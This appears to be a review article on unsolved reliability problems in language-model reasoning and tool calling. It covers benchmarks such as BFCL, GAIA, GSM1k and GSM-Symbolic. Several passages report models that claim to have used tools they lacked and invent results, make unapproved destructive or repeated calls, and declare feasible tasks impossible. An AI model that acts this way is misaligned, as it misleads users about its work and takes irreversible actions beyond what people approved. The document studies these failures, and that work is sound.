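# Unresolved reliability problems in large language model reasoning and tool use

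## What was known and what was open at the start of 2024

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large bodies of writing to predict what comes next. By the end of 2023 the best of them, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, could answer examination questions, write short programs and operate other software, but nobody could say with much confidence when they would do so correctly. A model might solve a hard problem and fail an easier one, or solve a problem once and fail it on the next attempt. The models lacked reliability. People can depend on a reliable system because it gives the same result on repeated attempts, holds steady under changes that should not matter, gives warning when it is likely to fail, and does limited harm when it fails. The problem affects both reasoning, where a model works from given information to a conclusion, and tool use, where it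 calls on outside software such as a search engine or a database.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it turns those scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks the token with the highest score almost every time.

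Each sampled token becomes part of the input for all later ones. An unlucky early token can therefore change the whole solution, and the same model can give two different answers to the same question. Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but does not correct errors. If a model's most probable answer is wrong, it will give that answer nearly every time at a low temperature. Access to the live web adds more variation. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that correctness on questions requiring web searches varies between runs because the agents fetch live results and chain many steps together.

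A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils and returns 15 pencils, and a model is asked how many are left. A model that answers at once has to produce "81" in a single prediction. With a chain of thought, it first writes that 12 times 8 is 96, and then only has to subtract 15 from the number it has written. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) summarises mathematical results that help explain this benefit for the transformer, the network design these models use. A transformer cannot solve some fairly simple problems in a single pass, such as checking whether a path joins two points in a network. If the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length, it can simulate any finite automaton (a simple machine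 with a fixed number of states). If the number can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, it can express every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These results show what some transformer could compute, but not whether training will find that transformer.

Self-consistency voting uses the randomness by having the model write several chains of thought for one question and keeping the most common answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of the problems right with one answer per problem, 82.5% with a vote among three answers, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine.

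Majority voting improves accuracy less than it would if GPT-3.5 had the same 76.7% probability of success on every problem. In that case, a majority of nine independent attempts would be right on about 96% of problems. The actual gain is smaller because the errors cluster. On some problems the model is wrong more often than not, and its wrong answers are always or nearly always the same, so the vote selects that wrong answer.

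### Tools, retrieval and agents

A tool call is structured text that a model generates to have outside software run a named function with given arguments. Before the user types anything, a developer adds each function's name, purpose and accepted arguments to the text that the model receives. For example, a shop's developer might describe a function called get_order, which looks up a purchase by its number. When a customer asks where order 4417 is, the model can generate, still one token at a time, a short block in a fixed format that names get_order and gives 4417 as the argument. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the function against the shop's database and appends the result to the text. The model then continues with another call or a reply to the customer.

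The model does not run the tools itself. It generates text to write the request and again to interpret the result, and it can make mistakes in both steps. It can choose the wrong function, fill in the wrong order number, omit a necessary call, or report a delivery date that the database never returned. *GAIA*, a benchmark for general assistants (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), shows a case where GPT-4 succeeded. Equipped with a tool for running programs, it received a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and a question about the total for food without drinks. It wrote Python code to load the file and add up the sales of burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, and got the correct total of $89,706.00. In such a case, running the code guarantees that the addition is correct, but the model chose to leave out the soda column, and no software checked that choice.

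In retrieval, a search system finds material that seems relevant and adds it to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on facts newer or more specific than those in the training data. Tying an answer to outside evidence in this way is called grounding, and it can work only as well as the search does. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on repairing faults in real software projects that average 438,000 lines of code, far more than the models could take in at once. Its search method, BM25, ranks files by the words they share with the fault report. With room for 27,000 tokens, BM25 found all the files changed in the human repair in about 40% of cases, and none of them in almost half. When the room was increased from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the average share of those files that it found rose from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.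 Jimenez and colleagues attribute the fall to the models' difficulty in locating the faulty code among so much other text.

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, reads the results and acts again. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop formally for an agent that uses websites. At step t, the agent produces an action a_t based on the user's request, the current observation o_t (the web page) and its earlier actions and observations. The action changes the state of the site, which returns a new observation, o_{t+1}. An action can be as small as clicking the "Add to Cart" button (element 1582).

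A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies its tools, files, instructions and loop. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. On GAIA's middle difficulty level, GPT-4 scored 2.6% with no tools but only 0.4% inside AutoGPT, an early harness that let it choose tools automatically. The harness still affected scores when models improved. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% on GAIA at its low reasoning setting in one harness and 55.8% at its high setting in another.

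### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks a system does correctly. Two systems with the same accuracy can deserve very different degrees of trust. For example, two systems that process refunds might each be right 90% of the time, but one fails on every foreign-currency purchase, a tenth of the total, and handles the rest correctly, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any request.

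Once A's operator has found the pattern, she can send foreign-currency refunds to a person and leave the other requests to the system. B's operator has no group of requests she can safely leave unchecked. A vote among three independent attempts, however, raises B's success rate to 97.2%, while A's stays the same. If each system processes the same request ten times, A succeeds all ten times on 90% of requests and B on only 35%, a difference that the pass^k measure would later capture. But A's foreign customers get no working service, and until someone notices the pattern, people can mistake A's perfect consistency (the same result on every attempt) for competence.

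Real models mix the two kinds of failure, as the arithmetic votes show. They can also lack robustness, meaning that their performance drops when the wording or other incidental features of a task change. WebArena contains groups of tasks built from a common template. Zhou and colleagues examined 61 templates, and GPT-4 completed every variant for only four. Some of this inconsistency reflects differences in difficulty, since copying all of a company's software projects is more work than copying one, but a person who had learned to copy one would usually manage to copy them all.

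### The results of 2023

GPT-4 appeared able to solve nearly all school arithmetic problems. Huang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 95.5% on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, with one attempt at each. Results on three benchmarks released between July and November 2023 were less favorable.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Result in 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | GPT-4: 95.5% | not measured in the same test |
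| WebArena | 812 tasks on working copies of websites | Best GPT-4 agent: 14.41% | 78.24% |
| SWE-bench | Repairs for 2,294 faults and requests in real software | Claude 2: 1.96% | people wrote the reference repairs |
| GAIA | 466 questions that need searching, files and tools | GPT-4 with plugins: 15% | 92% |

GAIA's questions are easy to understand but tedious to answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. The person who wrote it needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the figure. GPT-4 correctly answered 30.3% of the easiest questions, 9.7% of the middle ones and none of the hardest. These scores overstate its ability, since Mialon and colleagues chose its plugins by hand to suit each question. WebArena uses a program to check what the agent has done, for instance whether a post has appeared in the right forum. SWE-bench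 uses the software project's own tests to check whether a model has resolved a problem. GPT-4 resolved only 3.4% of these problems, even when it received just the files that needed editing, cut down to the lines around the change.

These figures are now out of date. By October 2025 the best entry for GAIA in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4, scored 64.8% on the 165 public validation questions. At the start of 2024, the gap between GPT-4's scores on GSM8K and on the newer tasks had two possible explanations. One was that GPT-4 could reason but could not yet sustain it in an open setting. A GSM8K problem supplies everything needed in a few sentences and ends in a single number, whereas the newer tasks require a system to find information, act on it many times and finish with exactly the right result, so one mistake can make the whole task fail. The other explanation was that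 the GSM8K score was too high. The benchmark had been public since 2021, and Mialon and colleagues suspected that contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, had helped to bring such benchmarks close to solved.

### Four open questions

The research agenda by Anwar and colleagues, first circulated in April 2024, is the fullest statement of what researchers then considered unsettled. It lists 18 foundational challenges in scientific understanding, development methods and the technology's relation to society, with more than 200 research questions about them. Six of the challenges bear closely on reliability: estimating what models can do, the effects of scale, reasoning, agents, evaluation and trustworthiness. These six challenges and the problems raised in the 2023 papers can be summarized as four questions.

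A correct answer at the end of a plausible chain of thought might come from a method that would carry over to new problems, or from recall and rules of thumb. Anwar and colleagues described the evidence as mixed and the disagreement as wide. In one of their examples, GPT-4 counted less accurately when the right answer was a number that is improbable in text, such as 83, than when it was a more probable one, such as 100. A sound counting procedure would not be affected by how often people write a number down. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's arithmetic scores fell when it reviewed its own work without outside feedback.

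Researchers also did not know whether giving models tools and sources would keep their answers factual. Models produced hallucinations, statements that are plausible but false or unsupported, and a US lawyer had already filed a brief citing a court case that ChatGPT had invented. Anwar and colleagues mention retrieval and estimates of uncertainty as possible remedies, but warn that technical solutions might not come quickly, if at all. Even with access to the facts, a model could misjudge when to stop. WebArena includes requests that nobody can fulfil, such as finding a shop's telephone number on a site that does not give it. When told to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 recognised 77.8% of these requests, but it also declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. When Zhou and colleagues removed the instruction, overall success rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but recognition of the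 impossible tasks fell to 44.4%.

It was unclear how well tests measured a model's ability, because contamination of the training data with test problems could inflate its score and poor prompting could lower it. Anwar and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better on more popular programming and mathematics problems from two public websites, but only when the problems were published before its training data ended. GPT-4's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.9% to 84.3% with a special prompt and a tool for running code. Neither score is clearly a measure of GPT-4's mathematical ability, because the higher one also depends on the tool and the prompt writer's skill.

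The last question was why good test scores did not carry over to systems in use. One reason was that average scores are a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular case. Another, which Anwar and colleagues call the shape of capabilities, was that models fail in places where a person of similar overall skill would not, so users cannot predict the failures from experience with people. The problem was more serious for agents, because they act with less supervision and on instructions that leave much unsaid. Tests also measured only part of what a job requires. Jimenez and colleagues cautioned that running tests on a code repair is not enough to guarantee reliable performance, having found that generated code was often less thorough or readable than a programmer's. Mialon and colleagues noted that a system with a 1% error rate still needs someone to watch it, while a system with no errors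 does not, so a small difference in accuracy can change how work is organised.

### Would scale remove the failures?

All four questions involved a disagreement about what caused the failures. Some researchers expected the failures to fade as models grew. Increasing a model's size, training data and computing power lowered its average prediction error along regular curves, and larger models generally did better on reasoning tasks. A contest had identified tasks on which larger models did worse, but later work found that this trend reversed for almost all of them at the largest scale measured. The theoretical limits on a single pass were not a major obstacle either, because a chain of thought lifts many of them.

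Others thought the failures were inherent in the method. A model that learns from a fixed body of text, without acting on the world, may learn correlations and treat them as causes. Anwar and colleagues cite two papers with theoretical arguments that scaling cannot eliminate hallucination. Some faults grew with size; larger models, for example, were more likely to echo a user's political views. But a serious objection to the argument about causes was that text is full of descriptions of experiments, interventions and their outcomes, from which a model might learn how to find out what causes what.

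Much of the dispute was about how to interpret rising scores. If they reflected a general ability to reason, more scale should extend it to harder and less familiar problems. If they reflected contamination, or the special effort that developers put into mathematical training, progress might level off as soon as problems stopped resembling the training data. Anwar and colleagues described both possibilities and could not say which was right. They also allowed that a limitation might persist as models grew but be overcome by a different kind of training, which the debate over scale tends to obscure. Similarly, the arguments about hallucination left open whether an error that no amount of scaling eliminates may still become rare. Forecasting how rare would have required a scaling law for general reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues were still calling for researchers to find in 2024.

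## Calling tools correctly, from early 2024

A model that operates software has to do several things right, and a score for the whole task does not show which one went wrong. Suppose a customer writes to a shop's assistant: "The blue chair from order 4417 arrived broken. Please exchange it for a green one and email me the delivery date." The assistant can call functions that look up orders, search the catalogue, return or exchange items, and send email. The request can fail at six points.

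| Point | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a tool is needed | The model replies that it has arranged the exchange, but it has called nothing |
| Choosing the tool | It calls the return function, so the customer gets a refund and no chair |
| Filling in the arguments | It enters the item number of a table from the same order |
| Ordering the calls | It requests the exchange before checking whether the order is eligible |
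| Reading the result | It takes the order date from the result and emails it as the delivery date |
| Recovering from an error | The exchange times out, the model sends it again without checking, and the shop ships two chairs |

In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) describe mistakes they found in GPT-4o's conversations from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for airlines and shops. GPT-4o sometimes treated an exchange as a return. In one task, it tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed although the order's status no longer allowed it. Agents also confused functions with similar names, such as search_direct_flight and search_onestep_flight.

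Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) note in *ToolRobustBench* that when a model picks the wrong function, it usually supplies wrong arguments too, so a developer who sees only the arguments will try to fix the wrong step.

### Testing a single call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which appeared in early 2024, became the standard test of tool calls. A typical item in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of it in a public collection of evaluations, describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function, calc_binomial_probability, and should call it with the number of trials n set to 20, the number of successes k set to 5 and the probability p set to 0.6.

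BFCL's structural check parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree to identify its function name and arguments. It checks the function name, the required arguments and their data types (*APIGen*, 2024), and compares the call with a list of acceptable answers (*ChatGLM*, 2024). If a model swaps n and k, both are still whole numbers, but the call fails because they do not match the list. The other check runs the call and examines the result. A call with k set to 15 and p to 0.4 computes the probability of exactly 15 rolls that are not sixes, which is the same event with the same probability, about 0.13%. This call passes when executed but fails the structural check unless the test's writers listed it as an acceptable answer. Because the structural check does not require running the functions, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) could extend the test to thousands of them in *The Berkeley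 Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

Models soon did well on such items. By June 2024 IBM's Granite-20B-FunctionCalling had an overall score of 84.71%, according to *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024). Some models did worse at recognising when none of the functions suited the request. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 59.25% on the structural check and 70.01% on execution, but only 45.83% on these items. High scores on them can mislead, because a model that never produces a call gets them all right. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports almost perfect scores on BFCL's hallucination items for two models that struggled with even simple calls.

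ToolBench offered more than 16,000 real interfaces with automatically written instructions, but real services go offline, change and limit how often a client may call them. A model's score could therefore fall because a service was down. *Granite-Function Calling Model* found the same weakness in the part of BFCL that used live web interfaces. StableToolBench replaced the live services with stored and simulated responses, which let researchers repeat a test under the same conditions but made the tests less realistic. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, points out that StableToolBench neither introduces faults in a controlled way nor measures whether a model succeeds repeatedly.

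### Forcing a call into the right format

Malformed calls, with a missing bracket or a word where a number belongs, have a nearly complete technical remedy. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model rules out every token that would break the required format. It works as follows:

1. The software turns the descriptions of the available functions into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid call.
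2. Before each token, it works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid call. After the opening of a function name, for example, A contains only tokens that continue the name of an available function.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a probability of zero.
4. It draws a token from those that remain, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The token that marks the end enters A only when the call is complete.

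For a token i in A, the probability formula from the previous section becomes

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_{j in A} exp(z_j / T)

At every step, the text so far can be completed into a valid call, and the model can stop only when the call is complete. The result is always well formed if the model finishes before it reaches its token limit, but the procedure doesn't check whether the arguments are true. Suppose a customer asks to cancel "my order" without giving a number, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to starting a question about which order and 0.06 to starting a call. If the grammar allows only calls, the mask rules out the question and raises the probability of a call to 1, so the model has to fill in an order number it was never given.

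A better grammar lets the model reply to the user instead of calling a tool. In *LEAP* (2026), a small model predicts a larger model's next action under a grammar built from the visible tools, which permits either a group of calls or a fixed marker for a reply. This grammar doesn't force a call, but the model must still produce the marker at the right times.

Researchers disagree about whether format limits also harm reasoning. They could do so by making the model answer before it has worked anything out, which happens when the format has no room for a chain of thought or puts the answer field ahead of the explanation. Masking invalid tokens one step at a time can also distort the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model begins 60% of its outputs with A and 40% with B, but only 1% of the continuations after A are valid and all of those after B are. Outputs beginning with A should then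 make up about 1.5% of valid outputs. With masking, the model still begins with A 60% of the time, because a valid ending remains possible at that point, and is then forced towards an ending to which it had given a low probability.

The reply is that these faults belong to particular formats, and that a developer can let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to the call. This answers the objection that the model has no room to reason. In *LEAP*, the larger model reasons before it writes its calls, while the small one, which works under the grammar, does not. Masking still causes some distortion, though it should be small where a well-trained model would have written a valid call anyway.

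### Conversations with several turns

Later versions of BFCL moved from single calls to conversations in which the model works on simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel agency. After each turn, the scorer compares the state of the services with the state a reference solution produces, and checks that the model has obtained the results the reference calls returned. A model can therefore pass without following the reference solution's steps, but it can also pass after making needless or harmful calls, if those calls don't affect the final state.

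In November 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych (*CAREFUL-Bench*, 2026) replayed such conversations call by call. They counted a call as destructive if it deleted or overwrote data, reached other people, moved money or acted on a physical object such as a car. They then recalculated each model's score, failing any conversation with a destructive call beyond those in the reference or with a needless repeat of a call that changes something each time it runs.

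| Model | Official multi-turn score | Score after the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |

The official leader is a small open model from a line trained specifically for function calling. It falls behind Sonnet 5.5 because it made 48 additional destructive calls in the 200 basic conversations, while Sonnet made 17. Some of these calls may have been legitimate, since a model can move a file by copying it and deleting the original. The comparison omits the strongest models of late 2026 because Kovalenko and Redchych had $100 for commercial models, which was not enough for Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

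BFCL also has conversations in which a necessary function or value is missing at one turn and arrives at the next. The right response is to ask for it, but the scorer skips that turn. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether models hold off from acting when something is missing, using 223 pairs of requests that match except that one is complete and the other is not. In one item, the user wants to buy shares but does not name the company. Only attempts to change something, such as placing an order, counted as acting, since looking up a price does no harm. A model that always acts and a model that never acts both score 50%.

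OpenAI's GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and did not act on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7% was the best of seven models, but it came sixth under the official scorer on the same incomplete items, with 32.7%. This is partly because BFCL's user follows a script and cannot answer questions, so a model that asks an extra question fails. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act without asking, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but its decisions did not measurably improve. A developer who trained a model to raise its official score would therefore be training it to guess when a request is incomplete.

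### Tools offered through a common protocol

Many services now offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. A service's developer can label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. Kovalenko and Redchych added such labels to BFCL's function descriptions and found no measurable change in accuracy for any of eight models. The number of additional destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five, including Falcon3-7B, where it rose from 366 to 464. The models received no instruction to use the labels, and a clear one might help, but developers cannot count on the labels alone to prevent harmful calls.

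LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas test models on MCP tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), people inspected recorded calls from both, as well as from BFCL and τ²-Bench, and judged whether the user had got what they asked for. Liu and Han report that the human and automatic verdicts disagreed 18.5% of the time across the four benchmarks, mostly because of mislabelled items and overly rigid comparisons of final states. With that much disagreement, a lead of a few points on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model uses tools better.

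### Calls to missing tools and needless calls

Training a model to reason better can make it more likely to invent a tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built requests around 296 tools and then withheld the tool each request needed. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. When asked to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it did not have, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reported using the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

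Yin and colleagues compared models with and without additional reasoning. Another model judged each response and also counted a direct answer as a hallucination, since the answer could not have come from the tool.

| Comparison | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training to reason and call tools | 34.8% to 90.2% | 54.7% to 100% |
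| Qwen3-8B, reasoning switched off and on | 4.1% to 5.4% | 36.2% to 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 10.8% to 17.6% | 33.8% to 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2, standard and reasoning versions | 1.0% to 4.4% | 15.5% to 21.3% |

Hallucination rates rose in every comparison, but the very large jump occurred in a small model trained in a particular way. Training on school arithmetic, with no tools involved, also raised the rates. To test whether reasoning was responsible, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same tool tasks without having it reason first. Its hallucination rate with no tools reached only 41.4%. This suggests that reasoning is a cause but does not prove it, because the model that did not reason also learned the tasks less well, with a reward of 0.28 compared with 0.45 for the one that did.

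Telling the model not to use tools it had not been given barely helped, lowering the 90.2% rate to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Ordinary tests would have missed the problem, because the training that produced the 90.2% rate had also raised the model's score on BFCL's basic conversations from 13.6% to 23.5%.

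Among more recent models, using the wrong available tool appears to be a bigger problem than inventing one. Liu and Han counted 343 attempts to change something when the function for the job was missing. Only five called the missing function by name, and the rest used other functions. Some of these still achieved the intended result, but most of those that Liu and Han could check did not. Constrained decoding can prevent a model from inventing a function name, but not from making a valid call to the wrong function.

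Model families differ greatly in how often they call tools needlessly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models access to tools and 250 questions that they should have answered directly. Most models called a tool on fewer than 2% of the questions. Llama-3.1-70B did so on 77.73%, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. The two models are about the same size, so the difference probably comes from training.

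### Reading results and recovering from errors

Soni's other 750 tasks required a tool, and each tool returned a value different from the one a model would probably give from memory. The best model, xAI's Grok-4.3, called the tool and used the result properly in 86.33% of these tasks. It skipped the tool in 11.80%, ignored the result in 1.74% and added invented details in 0.13%. When it called the tool, it used the result faithfully about 98% of the time. The test always counts following the tool as correct. This is appropriate for a share price or a patient's record, but it would also reward a model for relying on a broken tool.

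Incomplete or misleading results cause far more trouble. Zheng and colleagues introduced disruptions at four points in tool use: the tool descriptions, the user's request, the returned content and the tool's execution. They tested seven models on 15,456 cases, and performance fell most when they altered the returned content, for instance by adding a plausible wrong value or removing evidence. Soni's results suggest that models can copy a clear value into an answer, but Zheng and colleagues' results show that they are much worse at working out which part of a messy response to believe.

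Recovery from errors is also uneven. Gupta deliberately made tools fail, and a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Mishra and colleagues found that after an error or an empty result, an agent could lose track of the rest of the request. In Kovalenko and Redchych's basic conversations, Falcon3-7B needlessly repeated 71 calls that take effect each time they run, so a repeated order could ship two chairs instead of one. The two Claude models made no such repeats, although 86 of Sonnet 5.5's calls and 103 of Haiku 5.5's failed.

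### Whether repeated runs make the same calls

A developer who tests a tool-using system also needs to know whether it will do the same thing next time. In a study dated April 2026, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan scored the similarity of two runs by the functions they called:

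similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

If one run searches the email, looks up the contact and creates the event, and another skips the lookup, the sequences differ by one edit out of three calls, so their similarity is 0.67. The average over all pairs of runs was 0.87. For arguments, Yagubyan divided the number of name-and-value pairs that two calls shared by the number of distinct pairs in either call. That average was only 0.69. The models therefore usually chose the same functions in the same order but gave them different arguments.

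Differences in the choice of functions mattered more. Where the sequences of functions were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less alike. Consistency of arguments did not predict success, probably because many differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. It would be unsafe to extend that finding to payments or medical doses, where a small change in one argument can make the call wrong. Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two calls, because 60% of the first differences appeared there. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so runs had little room to diverge later. The models were also older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

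### What is largely solved

Constrained decoding solves the problem of producing a valid call wherever developers use it. Choosing a function and filling in its arguments is close to solved for a single, clear request when the model has everything it needs. Patil and colleagues already found in 2025 that the best models did very well on such requests. Most recent models rarely call a tool for a question they can answer directly.

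The unsolved problems depend on information that is not in the call itself. A program can verify that an order number has the right form, but not that the customer meant that order. Models still guess missing values, substitute one function for another and misread unclear results, so they can make a valid call that does the wrong thing. Asking the user would catch some of these errors, but models seldom ask for permission. Kovalenko and Redchych gave nine models a simulated user who could approve or refuse an action. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call approved beforehand. Many of those requests were explicit enough to need no approval, so the figure overstates the danger, but when models act without asking, the user has little chance to stop a mistaken call before it runs.

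## Reworded test problems and the question of recall, from May 2024

GPT-4 scored 95.5% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but it was unclear whether the model was good at arithmetic or had been trained on the questions. The same doubt applies to coding tests. To distinguish skill from recall, researchers changed the problems and checked whether the scores dropped.

### New problems of the same difficulty

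In May 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI replaced the whole test with new problems, which people wrote without help from language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote another that needed a set number of steps and only the four basic operations. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and has to work out the selling price per share that would give a total profit of $24 ($44).

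Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded those where the answers disagreed. After an audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems were left. Because models do worse with larger numbers, the researchers kept only the 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, and called this set GSM1k.

A lower score on GSM1k would not be evidence of recall if the new problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether they were. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.

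Scores fell by up to about 8 percentage points on GSM1k. Microsoft's small Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memorisation. They used each model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to generate GSM8K's test problems word for word. Text that a model has seen in training tends to get a higher probability. Models that gave the test problems a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This is consistent with partial memorisation but doesn't prove it, because training a model on imitations of GSM8K could raise both figures without using the test itself. The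 correlation also leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

Models that had memorised test problems could still solve new ones. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone, and inferred that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has seen the answers. Strong models also show smaller drops because they have little to gain from recall. A model that can solve 95% of the problems without recall can gain at most 5 points by remembering the rest, so a small drop does not show that its training data contained no test problems.

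### One problem in fifty versions

GSM1k gives each model a second score, but it cannot show what happens when a single problem changes. In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. One of them, in simplified wording, goes like this:

> [Name] has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings. [Name] buys a tube of bouncy balls and now has T toys. How many balls were in the tube?

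The answer is always T − x − y − z. A program picks values from a set range for each variable and makes sure the answer is a whole number. The first row below has the numbers from GSM8K, and the other two are variants that the template's ranges allow.

| Version | x | y | z | T | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Variant about Maya | 40 | 25 | 12 | 197 | 120 |
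| Variant about Omar | 87 | 64 | 35 | 342 | 156 |

Anyone who can solve the original problem can set up the other two. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, generated 50 variants of each problem and gave all 5,000 to 25 models. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that change the calculation. For another set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

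| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the problems made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Scores also varied between sets of 100 variants. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

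Small models did much worse when clauses were added to the problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, making the answer $18. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause. The model got slightly better at such problems but worse at those with two added clauses.

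They took the steepening decline as evidence that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. But any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will fail more often on longer problems. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a three-step solution succeeds 86% of the time and a six-step one 74%. The same problem of interpretation affects tests that use increasingly long puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before it answers), barely declined.

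Accuracy fell most when an irrelevant clause was added. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, since small ones count too, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the problem includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell the most, to more than 65 points below its score on the full GSM8K test.

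The stronger models tested did not return to their earlier scores even when they were shown eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solution steps from their training data.

### Were the drops real?

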